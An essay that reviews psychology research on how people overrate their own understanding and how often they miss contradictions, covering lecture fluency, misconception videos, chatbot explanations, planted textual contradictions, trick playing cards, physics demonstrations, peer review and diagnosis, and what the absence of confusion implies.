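A lecturer can make material feel easy without changing the content. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which the same instructor explained why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember almost half of the material, and the others expected to remember about a quarter. On the test, both groups remembered about a quarter or slightly less.

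In a second experiment, students could study a script of the video for as long as they liked before the test. Those who had seen the smooth version didn't study the script for significantly less time than the others, so their extra confidence doesn't seem to have made them stop early.

Later experiments have given mixed results on whether a smooth delivery improves learning. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues again found that it made students more confident without teaching them more. But in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) found that it can also affect how much students learn. Students who feel that they have learned more from a smooth lecturer may therefore sometimes be right.

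Students can also learn more while feeling that they have learned less. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) tested this in a physics course at Harvard. For 11 weeks, an experienced instructor taught everyone in the usual way. In the twelfth week, the researchers randomly assigned half of the students to a polished lecture and half to an active class, where students worked on problems in groups before seeing the solutions. The groups then swapped for another class. The two versions of each class covered the same material, and after each class the students took a test and rated how much they felt they had learned.

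Students in the active classes scored about half a standard deviation higher on the tests, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that real learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". He also said that course evaluations had gone up in every Harvard course he and his colleagues had converted to active teaching, and they did not conclude that students dislike active classes.

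The lecture's fluency is only one possible reason for the gap. ANU's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning* lists two others from the researchers. Beginners are poor judges of their own learning, and students may not realise that struggling with a hard problem is a sign that the class is working. The experiment changed all of these together, so it can't show how much of the gap came from fluency.

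Surveys of ordinary classes show a similar pattern. According to *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. The students weren't randomly assigned to these classes, though, and their answers don't show which group learned more.

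By contrast, in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which each group tried both active and passive classes, students felt they had learned more in the active ones. The researchers suggest that these students, who had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, may have been better at judging their own learning. The trial's measure of felt learning also included how much students enjoyed the session, so some may simply have liked the active classes more.

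### Can difficulty make people think harder?

If ease leads people to overrate their understanding, making a text harder to read might protect them. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind immediately, but the answer is five. Of the students who read the puzzles in ordinary type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small grey type.

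Other researchers couldn't repeat this result. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined 17 studies with more than 7,000 people and found that hard-to-read type made no difference. A reader who struggles with faint letters may blame the print for the difficulty and have no reason to doubt the answer of ten cents.

Other kinds of fluency may also matter less outside the laboratory. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) argues that there is little reason to think that artificially making a text easier or harder to see would harm real studying. It recommends that researchers test more realistic differences, such as those between lecturers. Its argument fits the evidence better than the idea that every kind of ease produces an illusion of understanding.

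### Videos that teach a mistake

In the lecture experiments, the explanations were correct and the students overestimated how much they had learned. The illusion is more serious if a wrong explanation can also make people feel they have understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested this with 149 trainee primary school teachers at a German university, most of whom knew little physics.

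The researchers made two videos about force, each a little over two minutes long, with the same pictures and narrator. One explained correctly that a force makes an object speed up, slow down or change direction, and that an object can keep moving without one. The other taught that moving objects store force and stop when it runs out. Both used the example of a golf ball that rolls to a stop, because of friction in the correct video and because it has used up its force in the other.

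Students took a test before and after watching the video. The test measured how often they chose correct answers and how often they chose answers that would be right if objects stored force. After the video, they also rated their agreement with statements such as "I understand what force means in physics".

| Measure | Students who saw the wrong video (69) | Students who saw the correct video (80) |
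|---|---|---|
| Correct ideas, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.48, then 0.50 | 0.45, then 0.63 |
| Wrong ideas, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.34, then 0.65 | 0.33, then 0.35 |
| Belief that they had understood, after (1 is strongest, 5 is weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |

Students who saw the video with the wrong explanation nearly doubled their score for wrong ideas, and they believed about as strongly as the other students that they had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected them to believe it more strongly, because the idea of stored force fits everyday experience well, such as when a bicycle slows down after the rider stops pedalling. But the difference between the groups was tiny, and judging from the spread of the ratings, a real difference of more than about a fifth of a point is unlikely.

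The cue account predicts this result. The two videos were about equally easy to follow, so students felt they understood equally well, even though only one group had learned the physics. The other group's new mental model even made a definite prediction, that a moving object must stop when its force runs out, and nearly everything they had seen on the ground seemed to confirm it.

Students may have trusted the video because it was part of a university study, and the belief score covered their opinion of the video as well as their opinion of their own understanding. Those who saw the correct video may also have been too confident, since they still scored only 0.63 for correct ideas. The problem also occurs outside experiments. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer describe a German YouTube video that introduces force by saying that a powerful person or a car has a lot of it. By June 2021 it had almost 600,000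 views, with 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

### Search engines and chatbots

Someone who looks up an explanation gets an answer easily and may forget how much of it came from elsewhere. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked people to search the internet for explanations, such as how a zipper works, and then to rate how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. The searchers rated themselves higher than people who hadn't searched, even though their searches couldn't have taught them the answers. Finding some answers online seems to have made them feel more knowledgeable in general.

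Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested whether a chatbot has a similar effect. They gave 102 university students four questions, including one about zippers, and randomly divided the students into three groups. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which replied with explanations the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT-4.5. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from. The third group got no explanations. All the students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote an explanation, and then rated it.

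Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more on a seven-point scale than in the group that read the same texts and by 0.90 more than in the group that got nothing. The chatbot users also wrote shorter explanations than the readers. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint about the same experiment, reports that the chatbot users' explanations were also less accurate, according to human coders and measures of the text.

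The larger fall in the chatbot group's ratings doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot made students more confident at first. These students also wrote worse explanations, and their ratings may have fallen further because they recognised this. Either way, they overestimated the explanations they were about to write by more than the readers did, although both groups had the same information. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.03), and with about 34 students in each group, the result needs replicating.

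The experiment also can't show what about the chatbot mattered. Unlike the readers, the students who used it had asked for the explanation and knew it came from ChatGPT. They may have read less carefully because they felt they could ask again, or because an answer to their own question seemed easier to follow. In the experiment, ChatGPT could give them only the prepared texts. Students who can ask a chatbot about the parts they don't understand might do better, or might just become more confident.

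## How often do people miss evidence against their own mental model?

People often miss evidence against their own mental model, but how often depends on the task. In experiments where researchers showed people contradictions or errors, people missed between about 10% and about 70% of them. When researchers also asked people how well they had understood, most of those who had missed a contradiction said they had understood well.

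To measure the rate directly, researchers would have to know that someone's mental model is wrong, ideally because the person has committed to a prediction that follows from it. They would then have to put contrary evidence where the person can easily see it and record whether the person noticed. Recording this is difficult because asking "Did anything seem odd?" alerts people that something was.

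Most experiments do only part of this. Lawson, for example, had people draw a bicycle with a real one in front of them, but didn't record what they had believed beforehand or whether the real one surprised them. In reading experiments, researchers supply the mental model themselves. People read a text that later contradicts itself, so the researchers know exactly what should seem wrong. But the readers formed that model only a minute or two earlier, and they may not care much about it.

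### Contradictions in a text

In *The illusion of knowing* (1982), Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, about the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. Two of each student's texts ended with neighbouring sentences that contradicted each other. In the politics text, for example, one sentence said that voters often changed their minds for no clear reason, and the next explained "this stability" in their opinions.

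The students knew that some texts contained contradictions and that finding them was part of the task. An experimenter first went through two examples with them. They had to write down the numbers of the conflicting sentences and explain the conflict, and they could reread as much as they liked. After each text, they rated how well they had understood it from 1 to 4.

They missed 66 of the 188 contradictions, or 35%. In 45 of those 66 cases they rated their understanding at 3 or 4. How many they missed depended heavily on the length of the text and the wording of the last sentence:

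| Text | Wording of the contradiction | Missed, out of 47 | Missed, with understanding rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As something already known ("this stability") | 5 (11%) | 3 |
| One paragraph | As something new ("thus stabilizing political opinions") | 15 (32%) | 7 |
| Three paragraphs | As something already known | 17 (36%) | 11 |
| Three paragraphs | As something new | 29 (62%) | 24 |

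Glenberg and colleagues think the wording matters because a phrase like "this stability" makes readers look back to see which stability the writer means, and they find the opposite. If the sentence presents stability as new information, readers have no reason to look back, so they add it to what they know. A longer text also gives them more ideas to connect the last sentence to, most of which don't conflict with it.

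Students who found the contradiction rated their understanding 3 or 4 more often (97 of 122 cases, or 80%) than those who missed it (68%). That is reasonable, since someone can understand a text well enough to see that it contradicts itself. Students who missed a contradiction were slightly less confident, but most of them still felt that they had understood the text.

In texts with no contradiction, students still reported one in the last two sentences 15% of the time when the text had one paragraph and 19% when it had three, so they weren't just reluctant to find fault.

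Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers who miss contradictions feel confident because they don't check their comprehension as they go. They assume that they understand until something interrupts them, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This takes no effort and usually works. But a reader who misses a contradiction may rate their comprehension highly only because nothing interrupted them.

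The same researchers had run two earlier studies with a harder, 1,600-word text about how people perceive the size of objects. Its last marked passage contradicted something the earlier text implied but never stated. In the first study, 92% of the 24 readers were fairly or very certain that they had understood this passage. In the second, 95% were, and none of them said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed a contradiction. Only 63% and 47% had been confident about the two earlier passages, so many readers probably hadn't understood enough to see the problem.

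### Missing a contradiction or explaining it away

Someone who doesn't report a contradiction may still have noticed it. *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* (Baker and Anderson, 1981) describes an earlier study in which Linda Baker planted confusing passages in texts, and college students identified only 38% of them. When she asked how they had read those passages, she found that many had worked out a link that made sense of the difficulty, dismissed it as trivial, or taken the text to mean something else.

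Baker and Anderson had 90 students read history texts on a computer, one sentence at a time. One paragraph called an economy poor, but then described its successful industries and flourishing farms. Afterwards the students saw the paragraph again, learned that some paragraphs contained an inconsistency, and had to pick the sentence responsible. About a third of their answers were wrong. Of the students who picked the right sentence, about 64% said they had noticed the problem on first reading. If they remembered correctly, only about 43% of students (64% of two thirds) both noticed an inconsistency while reading and could point to it later.

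The instructions warned half of the students about inconsistencies from the start, but these students did no better than the others. Baker and Anderson suggest that everyone was already reading carefully because they all expected questions about the text.

A follow-up with 36 other students, who had to explain their answers, found the opposite mistake. Only 29% correctly said that nothing was wrong with the paragraphs that had no planted inconsistency. Many objected that a paragraph conflicted with what they already believed, for instance about whether early Muslim society had serfs. Readers can therefore notice conflicts with their own beliefs more readily than contradictions within a text.

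José Otero and Walter Kintsch's *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992) looked at what readers remembered after missing a contradiction. They often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither, or they explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch simulated this with a theory of reading in which people give more weight to the statements that seem important. This normally helps, because nobody can keep every detail in mind, but in their account, people who miss contradictions do it too much. They believe so strongly in their overall interpretation, or in their prior beliefs, that they don't retain the statement that doesn't fit.

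Forgetting can't fully explain why children miss contradictions in a text. Ellen Markman's *Realizing That You Don't Understand* (1979) found that even 12-year-olds accepted a sizable share of essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies, although they could recall the relevant facts when asked and could draw the inferences. They noticed more contradictions when the essay stated both sides explicitly. *What causes children's failures to detect inconsistencies in text*, which tested 80 children in one experiment and 30 in another, attributes more of the failures to memory. Children who missed an inconsistency had more often failed to recall all of the conflicting information than failed to compare it.

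### Slowing down without noticing

People also react to contradictions that they don't report. They usually read a sentence more slowly if it conflicts with something earlier in the text, and researchers long took this as a sign that readers had noticed the conflict. *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023) tested whether they had. In one experiment, readers slowed down at the inconsistent sentences. In the next, people judged whether such sentences fit the story and missed almost half of the inconsistencies. But when the researchers turned the sentences into direct questions, people were about as accurate on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones. They had taken in the information and could use it, but often didn't when judging a statement.

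This is a problem for the advice to pay attention to faint confusion. Yudkowsky described feeling a slight strain and dismissing it, but many of Singer's readers may have slowed down slightly without feeling anything.

*Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) repeated the judging task with 180 adults online. In one story, two elderly men in a park watch some people playing cards. Several sentences later, one of the men wants to go back to the chess game. Participants judged every sentence of every story and missed 44% of the contradictions. When a picture illustrated the earlier detail, such as the card game, they still missed 42%. They wrongly rejected only 4% or 5% of the sentences that fit. Seven participants pressed the "consistent" key every time, so inattention may explain a few of the misses, but not most.

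After reading all the stories, participants chose from a list what they had seen the men playing. For the contradictory stories without pictures, about 22% of the answers left out the card game, but people had missed 44% of the contradictions. So in at least roughly a fifth of cases, people seem to have overlooked the contradiction even though they could later pick out the fact it contradicted.

Frick and Schüler then ran two more experiments, with 276 and 233 people, in which some contradictions depended entirely on a picture. For example, the text mentioned only "a game", and the picture showed cards. People missed 58% of these contradictions in one experiment and 44% in the other, where the instructions included an example of a picture that contradicted the text. The true rates may be higher, because people also objected to about a quarter of the same sentences when there was no picture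 to contradict them. Perhaps they objected because the text had suddenly become more specific, and some of the people who seemed to notice a contradiction with the picture may have objected for the same reason.

### Trick cards

In the reading experiments, people could overlook a contradiction because they had forgotten the earlier sentence. With a red six of spades, both halves of the contradiction are on the same card. Bruner and Postman showed 28 students normal cards and trick cards like this one. They showed each card for 10 milliseconds at first, then for longer until the student named it correctly twice in a row. On average, students needed 28 milliseconds for a normal card and 114 milliseconds for a trick card.

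At some point, 27 of the 28 students reported a trick card as a normal one. But each student had many chances to make this mistake, mostly when the cards were shown so briefly that anyone might misread them. Students still hadn't recognised about 10% of the trick cards when they could see them for a full second, which is a fairer measure, whereas they had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times.

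The students' remarks show how felt confusion can start. Some had a "sense of wrongness" before they could say what was wrong. Six complained that the symbols were upside down or the wrong way around, which would have been true if the card were the spade or heart they took it for, and four of those six later recognised the card. Others saw a compromise, such as a purple six of hearts, and apparently felt no need to look further. Sixteen students became thoroughly confused by a trick card at least once, but none ever did by a normal card.

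Students needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card if they hadn't seen one before, but only 84 if they had already seen two or three. Practice with the equipment doesn't seem to explain this, because students who had practised only on normal cards did no better with their first trick card. Apparently, students recognised trick cards faster when they expected that a card might be wrong. But the experiment was small and used hand-painted cards, and the one replication on record had mixed results.

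### Misremembered physics demonstrations

Physics lecturers often use demonstrations to correct students' wrong ideas, so these come closer to testing a real mental model than cards or short stories do. In one, two balls roll along tracks that start and end at the same heights, but one track dips in the middle. The ball on the dipped track wins because it moves faster through the dip and then slows only to the other ball's speed, so it keeps its lead. Many people expect a tie, since that ball speeds up and then slows down again.

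*Using math in physics* (2023) describes an engineering student, Calvin, who had watched this race the semester before. He complained to his new instructor that the old one's demonstrations had only shown students what they already knew. As an example, he said everyone had known that the balls in the race would tie, and that they had. The balls had not tied, so Calvin was remembering direct evidence against his mental model as confirmation of it.

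Calvin isn't a rare case. Researchers at two large universities asked introductory physics students what had happened in their lecture demonstrations, both straight afterwards and several weeks later. About one report in five contradicted the actual outcome. Students who had understood the physics beforehand were more likely to be right, so the error rate must have been higher than one in five among those who hadn't. According to *Classroom demonstrations*, by Harvard's Mazur Group, the errors arise partly because many students alter what they remember of a demonstration to fit their own ideas.

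In *Classroom demonstrations*, Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004) measured how much students learned from seven demonstrations in a physics course for future medical students, including the race between the two balls. Each week, some groups watched the demonstration and heard an explanation, some also wrote down a prediction first, some predicted and then discussed the result, and some didn't see it at all. At the end of the semester, 122 students answered questions about the same situations, without being reminded of the demonstrations.

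| What the students did | Answers | Right outcome | Right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the demonstration | 297 | 61% | 22% |
| Watched it | 220 | 70% | 24% |
| Predicted the outcome, then watched | 179 | 77% | 30% |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 158 | 82% | 32% |

Students who had simply watched a demonstration got its outcome wrong 30% of the time, and they could explain it no better than students who had not seen it. Some students must have forgotten the demonstration, and others may have tried to work out the answer without realising they had seen it, so not all of those errors are false memories like Calvin's.

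The students who predicted first come closest to meeting all three requirements for a direct measurement. Only 26% of their predictions in class were right, so most of them had a wrong mental model and then saw its prediction fail. Months later, 77% of their answers gave the right outcome, but only 30% gave a fully correct explanation. Many seem to have accepted the result without working out what was wrong with their mental model. They may well have been surprised at the time, but Crouch and colleagues didn't ask them about that.

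### Peer reviewers and doctors

Students in experiments have little at stake and know it's only an exercise, but journals ask peer reviewers to look for mistakes before publication. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into papers and sent these to the reviewers. In the first paper, reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, missing about 71%. Training made only a small difference.

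A reviewer who has found two fatal errors may see no point in listing the other seven, so reviewers probably missed fewer errors than they left out of their reports. But this can't explain the whole result, because reviewers who didn't recommend rejecting the paper reported fewer errors than those who did. Some of them were willing to have the paper published, possibly after changes, with major errors they hadn't mentioned.

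Doctors have to form a mental model of what is wrong with a patient and then notice if the evidence stops fitting it. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013) gave 118 doctors four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Since nearly all the diagnoses in the harder cases were wrong, the 6.4 mostly reflects confidence in wrong answers.

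The experiment doesn't show that the doctors overlooked a particular piece of evidence. Some may have noticed that a symptom didn't fit but found no better diagnosis. The more confident doctors did ask for fewer additional tests, though, so their confidence could also have led them to skip tests that would have contradicted their diagnosis.

### How well ratings of comprehension track test scores

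The doctors' confidence fell a little on the cases where they did much worse. For decades, psychologists have also studied whether readers can at least tell which texts they understood better than others. In a typical experiment, someone reads several texts, rates how well they understood each one, and takes a test on each. Metacomprehension accuracy is the correlation between a person's ratings and test scores. It is +1 if the texts they rated higher are always the ones they did better on, 0 if the ratings are unrelated to the scores, and −1 if the order is reversed.

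A 2020 meta-analysis found an average correlation of +0.24 between people's ratings of how well they understood texts and their test scores when they had no special help. Researchers often calculate this correlation by comparing the texts two at a time, leaving out ties. They take the percentage of pairs in which the text with the higher rating also got the higher score, and subtract the percentage in which it got the lower one. A correlation of +0.24 means that the ratings put 62% of the pairs in the right order and 38% in the wrong order (0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24), whereas guessing would get 50% right. A student who used these ratings to choose which of two chapters to reread would choose the wrong one almost four times in ten.

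This score measures whether people's ratings put the texts in the right order, not whether people are overconfident. Someone who rates every text far too high still scores a perfect +1 if the order is right, while someone whose average rating is exactly right can score 0. The low average therefore shows that people's feeling of understanding is a weak guide to which texts they understand better or worse, but not that they overestimate their understanding.

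The usual method may also understate how well people judge their own comprehension. The review *Metacomprehension* (2007) agrees that people's judgments are "quite poor" in these experiments, but argues that the most common way of measuring their accuracy may itself limit it, and reports high accuracy with a different method. Accuracy also depends on the type of test, because readers tend to judge their comprehension by how many details they can recall, which predicts their score on a test of details better than their score on a test of inferences.

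### Why there is no single rate

The studies count different things, so their results are not different estimates of the same number:

| Task | Who | Evidence shown | Share missed | Was confidence high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search short texts for contradictions (Glenberg and colleagues) | 94 students | Two neighbouring sentences that conflict | 35% of 188 contradictions | Yes, in 45 of 66 misses |
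| Pick out the inconsistent sentence (Baker and Anderson) | 90 students | One sentence that conflicts with others in its paragraph | About a third of answers wrong | Not reported |
| Judge every sentence of a story (Frick and Schüler) | 180, 276 and 233 adults | A sentence that conflicts with earlier text | 32% to 44% of contradictions | Not measured |
| The same, with the conflict only in a picture (Frick and Schüler) | 276 and 233 adults | A picture that conflicts with later text | 58%, then 44% | Not measured |
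| Name a playing card (Bruner and Postman) | 28 students | A card in the wrong colour, shown for up to a second | About 10% of trick cards | Sometimes, judging from their remarks |
| Report the outcome of a physics demonstration | Students at two universities | The demonstration itself | About 20% of reports wrong | Not reported |
| Predict the outcome of a demonstration seen earlier (Crouch and colleagues) | 122 students | The demonstration, during the semester | 30% of 220 answers wrong | Not measured |
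| Review a paper (Schroter and colleagues) | 607 reviewers | Nine major errors of method | About 71% of errors | Not reported |
| Diagnose harder cases (Meyer and colleagues) | 118 doctors | Written details of a patient | 94% of diagnoses wrong | Fairly, at 6.4 out of 10 |

An average of these figures would mostly reflect how hard the researchers had made the tasks. Glenberg and colleagues raised their own rate from 11% to 62% by adding two paragraphs and rewording a sentence. Also, only some of the tasks asked people to look for errors. And a wrong answer given months after a demonstration can have several causes besides a failure to notice.

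The studies also test different steps between having a wrong mental model and feeling confused. The reading experiments, the trick cards and the planted errors mostly test whether people notice a mismatch they are shown. Otero and Kintsch's recall results and Baker's interviews show that some people notice it and then explain it away. Crouch and colleagues tested what happens when people have to make a definite prediction first. We can't learn much from any of these experiments about how often people encounter contrary evidence, because the researchers supplied it. Metacomprehension accuracy doesn't test any single step, since the texts needn't contain anything that conflicts with what the reader believes.

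Outside the laboratory, people usually have to come across the evidence themselves, and nobody tells them to look for a contradiction. Both conditions should make them miss more. But people often get more than one chance to notice the same evidence. If each chance were independent, someone who misses a contradiction 35% of the time would miss it three times in a row only about 4% of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). The chances probably aren't independent, because the person brings the same mental model each time, like the student who looked at a black three of hearts and reported the three of spades 44 times.

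## How much does the absence of confusion tell you?

A mental model that causes no confusion is more likely to be right than one that does, but the absence of confusion may be only weak evidence for it. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how often the model would have caused confusion if it were wrong.

### A single check

As an illustration, suppose that 100 right and 100 wrong mental models each face a check that could expose a mistake. The check causes confusion for 50 of the wrong models and 10 of the right ones, since people sometimes feel confused even when they have understood something correctly. Of the 140 models that cause no confusion, 50 are wrong. The absence of confusion therefore lowers the chance that a model is wrong from 50% to about 36%.

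The result changes a lot if wrong mental models cause confusion more or less often:

| Wrong mental models that cause confusion | Chance of error after no confusion | Chance of error after confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 47% | 67% |
| 50% | 36% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |

In the first row, wrong mental models cause confusion no more often than right ones, so whether you feel confused is no evidence of whether your model is right. In the second row, confusion raises the chance of error from 50% to 67%, so it is worth taking seriously, but its absence lowers the chance by only three points. Yudkowsky's advice to act on confusion can therefore be good even when it would be a mistake to relax because you aren't confused.

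In most of the experiments that showed people contradictions or errors, participants noticed between about 30% and 90% of them. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, a person who felt no confusion would have a 44% chance of being wrong if people notice 30% of errors, and a 10% chance if they notice 90%. The chance is probably higher outside the laboratory.

The starting odds matter too. A beginner in a difficult subject might have an 80% chance of being wrong. With the 50% rate, feeling no confusion would lower that chance only to 69%.

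Becoming more sensitive to confusion, as CFAR suggests, helps only if people don't also become confused by things they have right. Suppose someone trains until 75% of their wrong mental models cause confusion, but so do 55% of their right ones. Of 200 mental models, half of them wrong, 25 wrong ones and 45 right ones now cause no confusion. The chance of error among these is 25/70, or 36%, the same as before. Confusion is also a worse guide than it was, since the chance of error when they feel it has fallen from 83% to 58%.

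### Repeated checks

Relying on a mental model many times without ever being confused is strong evidence that it is right, if the checks are independent. At the 50% rate, only about 3 of the 100 wrong mental models would get through five checks without causing confusion (100 × 0.5⁵), compared with 59 of the right ones (100 × 0.9⁵). The chance that a model that got through all five is wrong would be 3/62, or about 5%.

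But the checks may all miss the mistake for the same reason. The jacket wearer may have pulled the slider ten thousand times, but that only repeats one test, which their wrong account of the teeth passes every time. If 50 wrong mental models passed the first check because of a blind spot that all the checks share, they will pass the next four too. If the 90 right ones also keep passing, the chance of error stays at 36% however many times the person checks.

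The chance of error could even go up with more checks. Suppose people with right mental models have an independent 10% chance of feeling confused at each check. Only 59 of the 90 get through all five checks without feeling confused, but so do all 50 people with a blind spot. The chance of error is then 50/109, or 46%. In this case, someone who feels no confusion in five checks is slightly more likely to be wrong than someone who feels none in a single check.

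Most real cases probably fall between independent checks and a complete blind spot. To judge where a case falls, you can ask whether the later checks could have caught a mistake that the first one missed.

### The feeling of rightness

People also fail to catch mistakes because they stop checking. The psychologist Valerie Thompson has studied the "feeling of rightness", her term for how right the first answer that comes to mind seems. In her method, people answer a problem as quickly as they can, rate how right the answer feels, and then take as long as they like to reconsider it.

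In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) used this method with 40 students. The students judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from their premises, and rated on a seven-point scale how likely their first answer was to be correct. The higher the rating, the less time they tended to spend reconsidering (an average correlation of −0.44). They gave an average rating of 5.35 to the answers they kept and 3.86 to the ones they later changed.

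These correlations don't prove that the feeling makes people stop thinking, since a hard problem could both feel less certain and take longer.

*Meta-Reasoning*, a review by Ackerman and Thompson (2017), reports that the feeling that an answer is right depends partly on how quickly the answer comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. The feeling therefore isn't a good reason to stop thinking about a problem. The review describes an experiment in which people saw a problem, such as an anagram, followed by a possible solution. They judged the solution correct more often if it appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, even when it was wrong.

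Stewart and colleagues tested whether students' ratings depended on the speed of the whole process or only on how fast the answer came to mind. They slowed the computer mouse on half the trials, which added about three seconds to each first answer. The average rating barely changed (5.12 with the normal mouse and 5.10 with the slow one), which suggests that the ratings depended on how fast the answer came to mind. But speed is far from the whole explanation, because the correlation between the ratings and the time students took to start answering was only −0.17.

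### Do people sense their mistakes?

There is good evidence that people who give a wrong answer often have some doubt about it. The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues study this using problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball puzzle, where most people say that the ball costs ten cents instead of five. They compare this puzzle with a matched problem that has no trap, in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, the magazine costs $2, and people have to find the price of the banana. If people who fall for the trap notice nothing, they should be equally confident about both answers.

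De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, found that students who gave the tempting answer were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the matched problem. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.23, meaning that the switch between problems accounted for 23% of the variation in confidence ratings, after setting aside how confident each person was in general. In 2020, Machalani, Gallant and colleagues, in *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, repeated the experiment with 264 students and found the drop again. Their figures imply an effect size of 0.22, although half of their students solved the puzzle, compared with 21% in the original.

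In *Biased but in Doubt* (De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman, 2011), people judged which group someone probably belonged to, given a description of the person and the size of each group. When the description and the group sizes favored different groups, people usually went with the description, but their confidence was about 10% lower than when the two agreed, with an effect size of 0.18. This kind of effect size measures how consistent a drop is across people, and a consistent drop can still be small.

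The difference was larger in an experiment that measured discomfort instead of confidence. Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini (2014), in *Feelings of error in reasoning*, gave 145 Italian students a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle, then used a questionnaire to ask whether they had felt that something was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 24, students who had answered wrongly averaged 16.5 and those who had answered correctly averaged 8.8. On the matched problem without a trap, both groups averaged about 2.

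The gap between 16.5 and 8.8 is about 1.6 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages would flag about 79% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones. If half the answers were wrong, an answer scoring below the cut-off would have about a 21% chance of being wrong, so a lack of discomfort would be quite informative.

But Gangemi and colleagues found a much smaller gap in a second experiment, where 148 students chose between five and ten cents instead of coming up with an answer. Those who chose wrongly averaged 14.2 and those who chose correctly 11.3, a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations. The chance of error after a low score is about 39% by the same calculation.

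The questionnaire may also have created some of the feeling it measured. It described an unpleasant sensation of not having done the task exactly as one should, and then asked how strong it had been. A student who had felt nothing definite might look back at a tricky puzzle and decide they had felt uneasy.

### Lower confidence and low confidence

Critics of this research accept that people are often less confident when they fall for a trick problem, but doubt that these people know they are wrong. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, argues that someone who realises an answer is wrong should have low confidence in it, not just slightly less than usual. In two of his experiments, with 59 and 90 German students, people were as confident about their wrong answers to trick problems as about their correct answers to general knowledge questions.

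They were even more confident when they solved the trick problems, so their confidence was somewhat informative. But it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on general knowledge questions, few of which have an obvious tempting answer. In the first experiment, confidence in right and wrong answers differed by 1.24 standard deviations for general knowledge and only 0.47 for the trick problems. In a later experiment, people were less confident about wrong answers to trick problems than about correct answers to similar problems without a trap, as De Neys would predict. Even so, their average confidence in the wrong answers was above the middle of the scale.

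Averages also hide people who notice nothing. In *Response*, part of a published exchange with De Neys and his colleagues, Mata and Ferreira (2018) report that in one study, 52% to 56% of people who answered wrongly showed some sensitivity to the conflict, depending on the measure. In another study, 33% to 44% did. They also describe experiments in which people saw a trick problem and a slightly altered version without the trap, and had to say whether anything had changed. When superficial clues such as length were removed, only 10.7% of those who had answered wrongly noticed the change.

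Mata and Ferreira suggest that many people never take in the words that create the conflict. Someone who reads "the bat costs $1 more than the ball" as "the bat costs $1" has solved a different problem correctly and has no reason to feel confused. They add that their measure understates how often people in general detect the conflict, because it leaves out everyone who noticed it and answered correctly.

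More recent work from De Neys's group shows both sides of the disagreement. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, used questions with a false detail, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although in the Bible it was Noah. In the first experiment, 100 Americans had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, rated their confidence, and then answered again with no time limit.

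When people missed the false detail, they were 72% confident in their first answer on average, compared with 90% for correct answers to questions without one. The effect was modest (0.23 standard deviations), but people seem to have had some doubt even when they had little chance to think.

Most of the doubt came from people who went on to correct themselves. Their confidence in their first answer was 0.85 standard deviations lower than that of people who correctly answered an ordinary question both times. For people who gave a wrong answer both times, the difference was only 0.13, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers left out "don't know" answers. People who were wrong both times accounted for 63% of all attempts at the questions with a false detail. Beucler and colleagues also found that people doubted their wrong answers less on questions that fooled more people.

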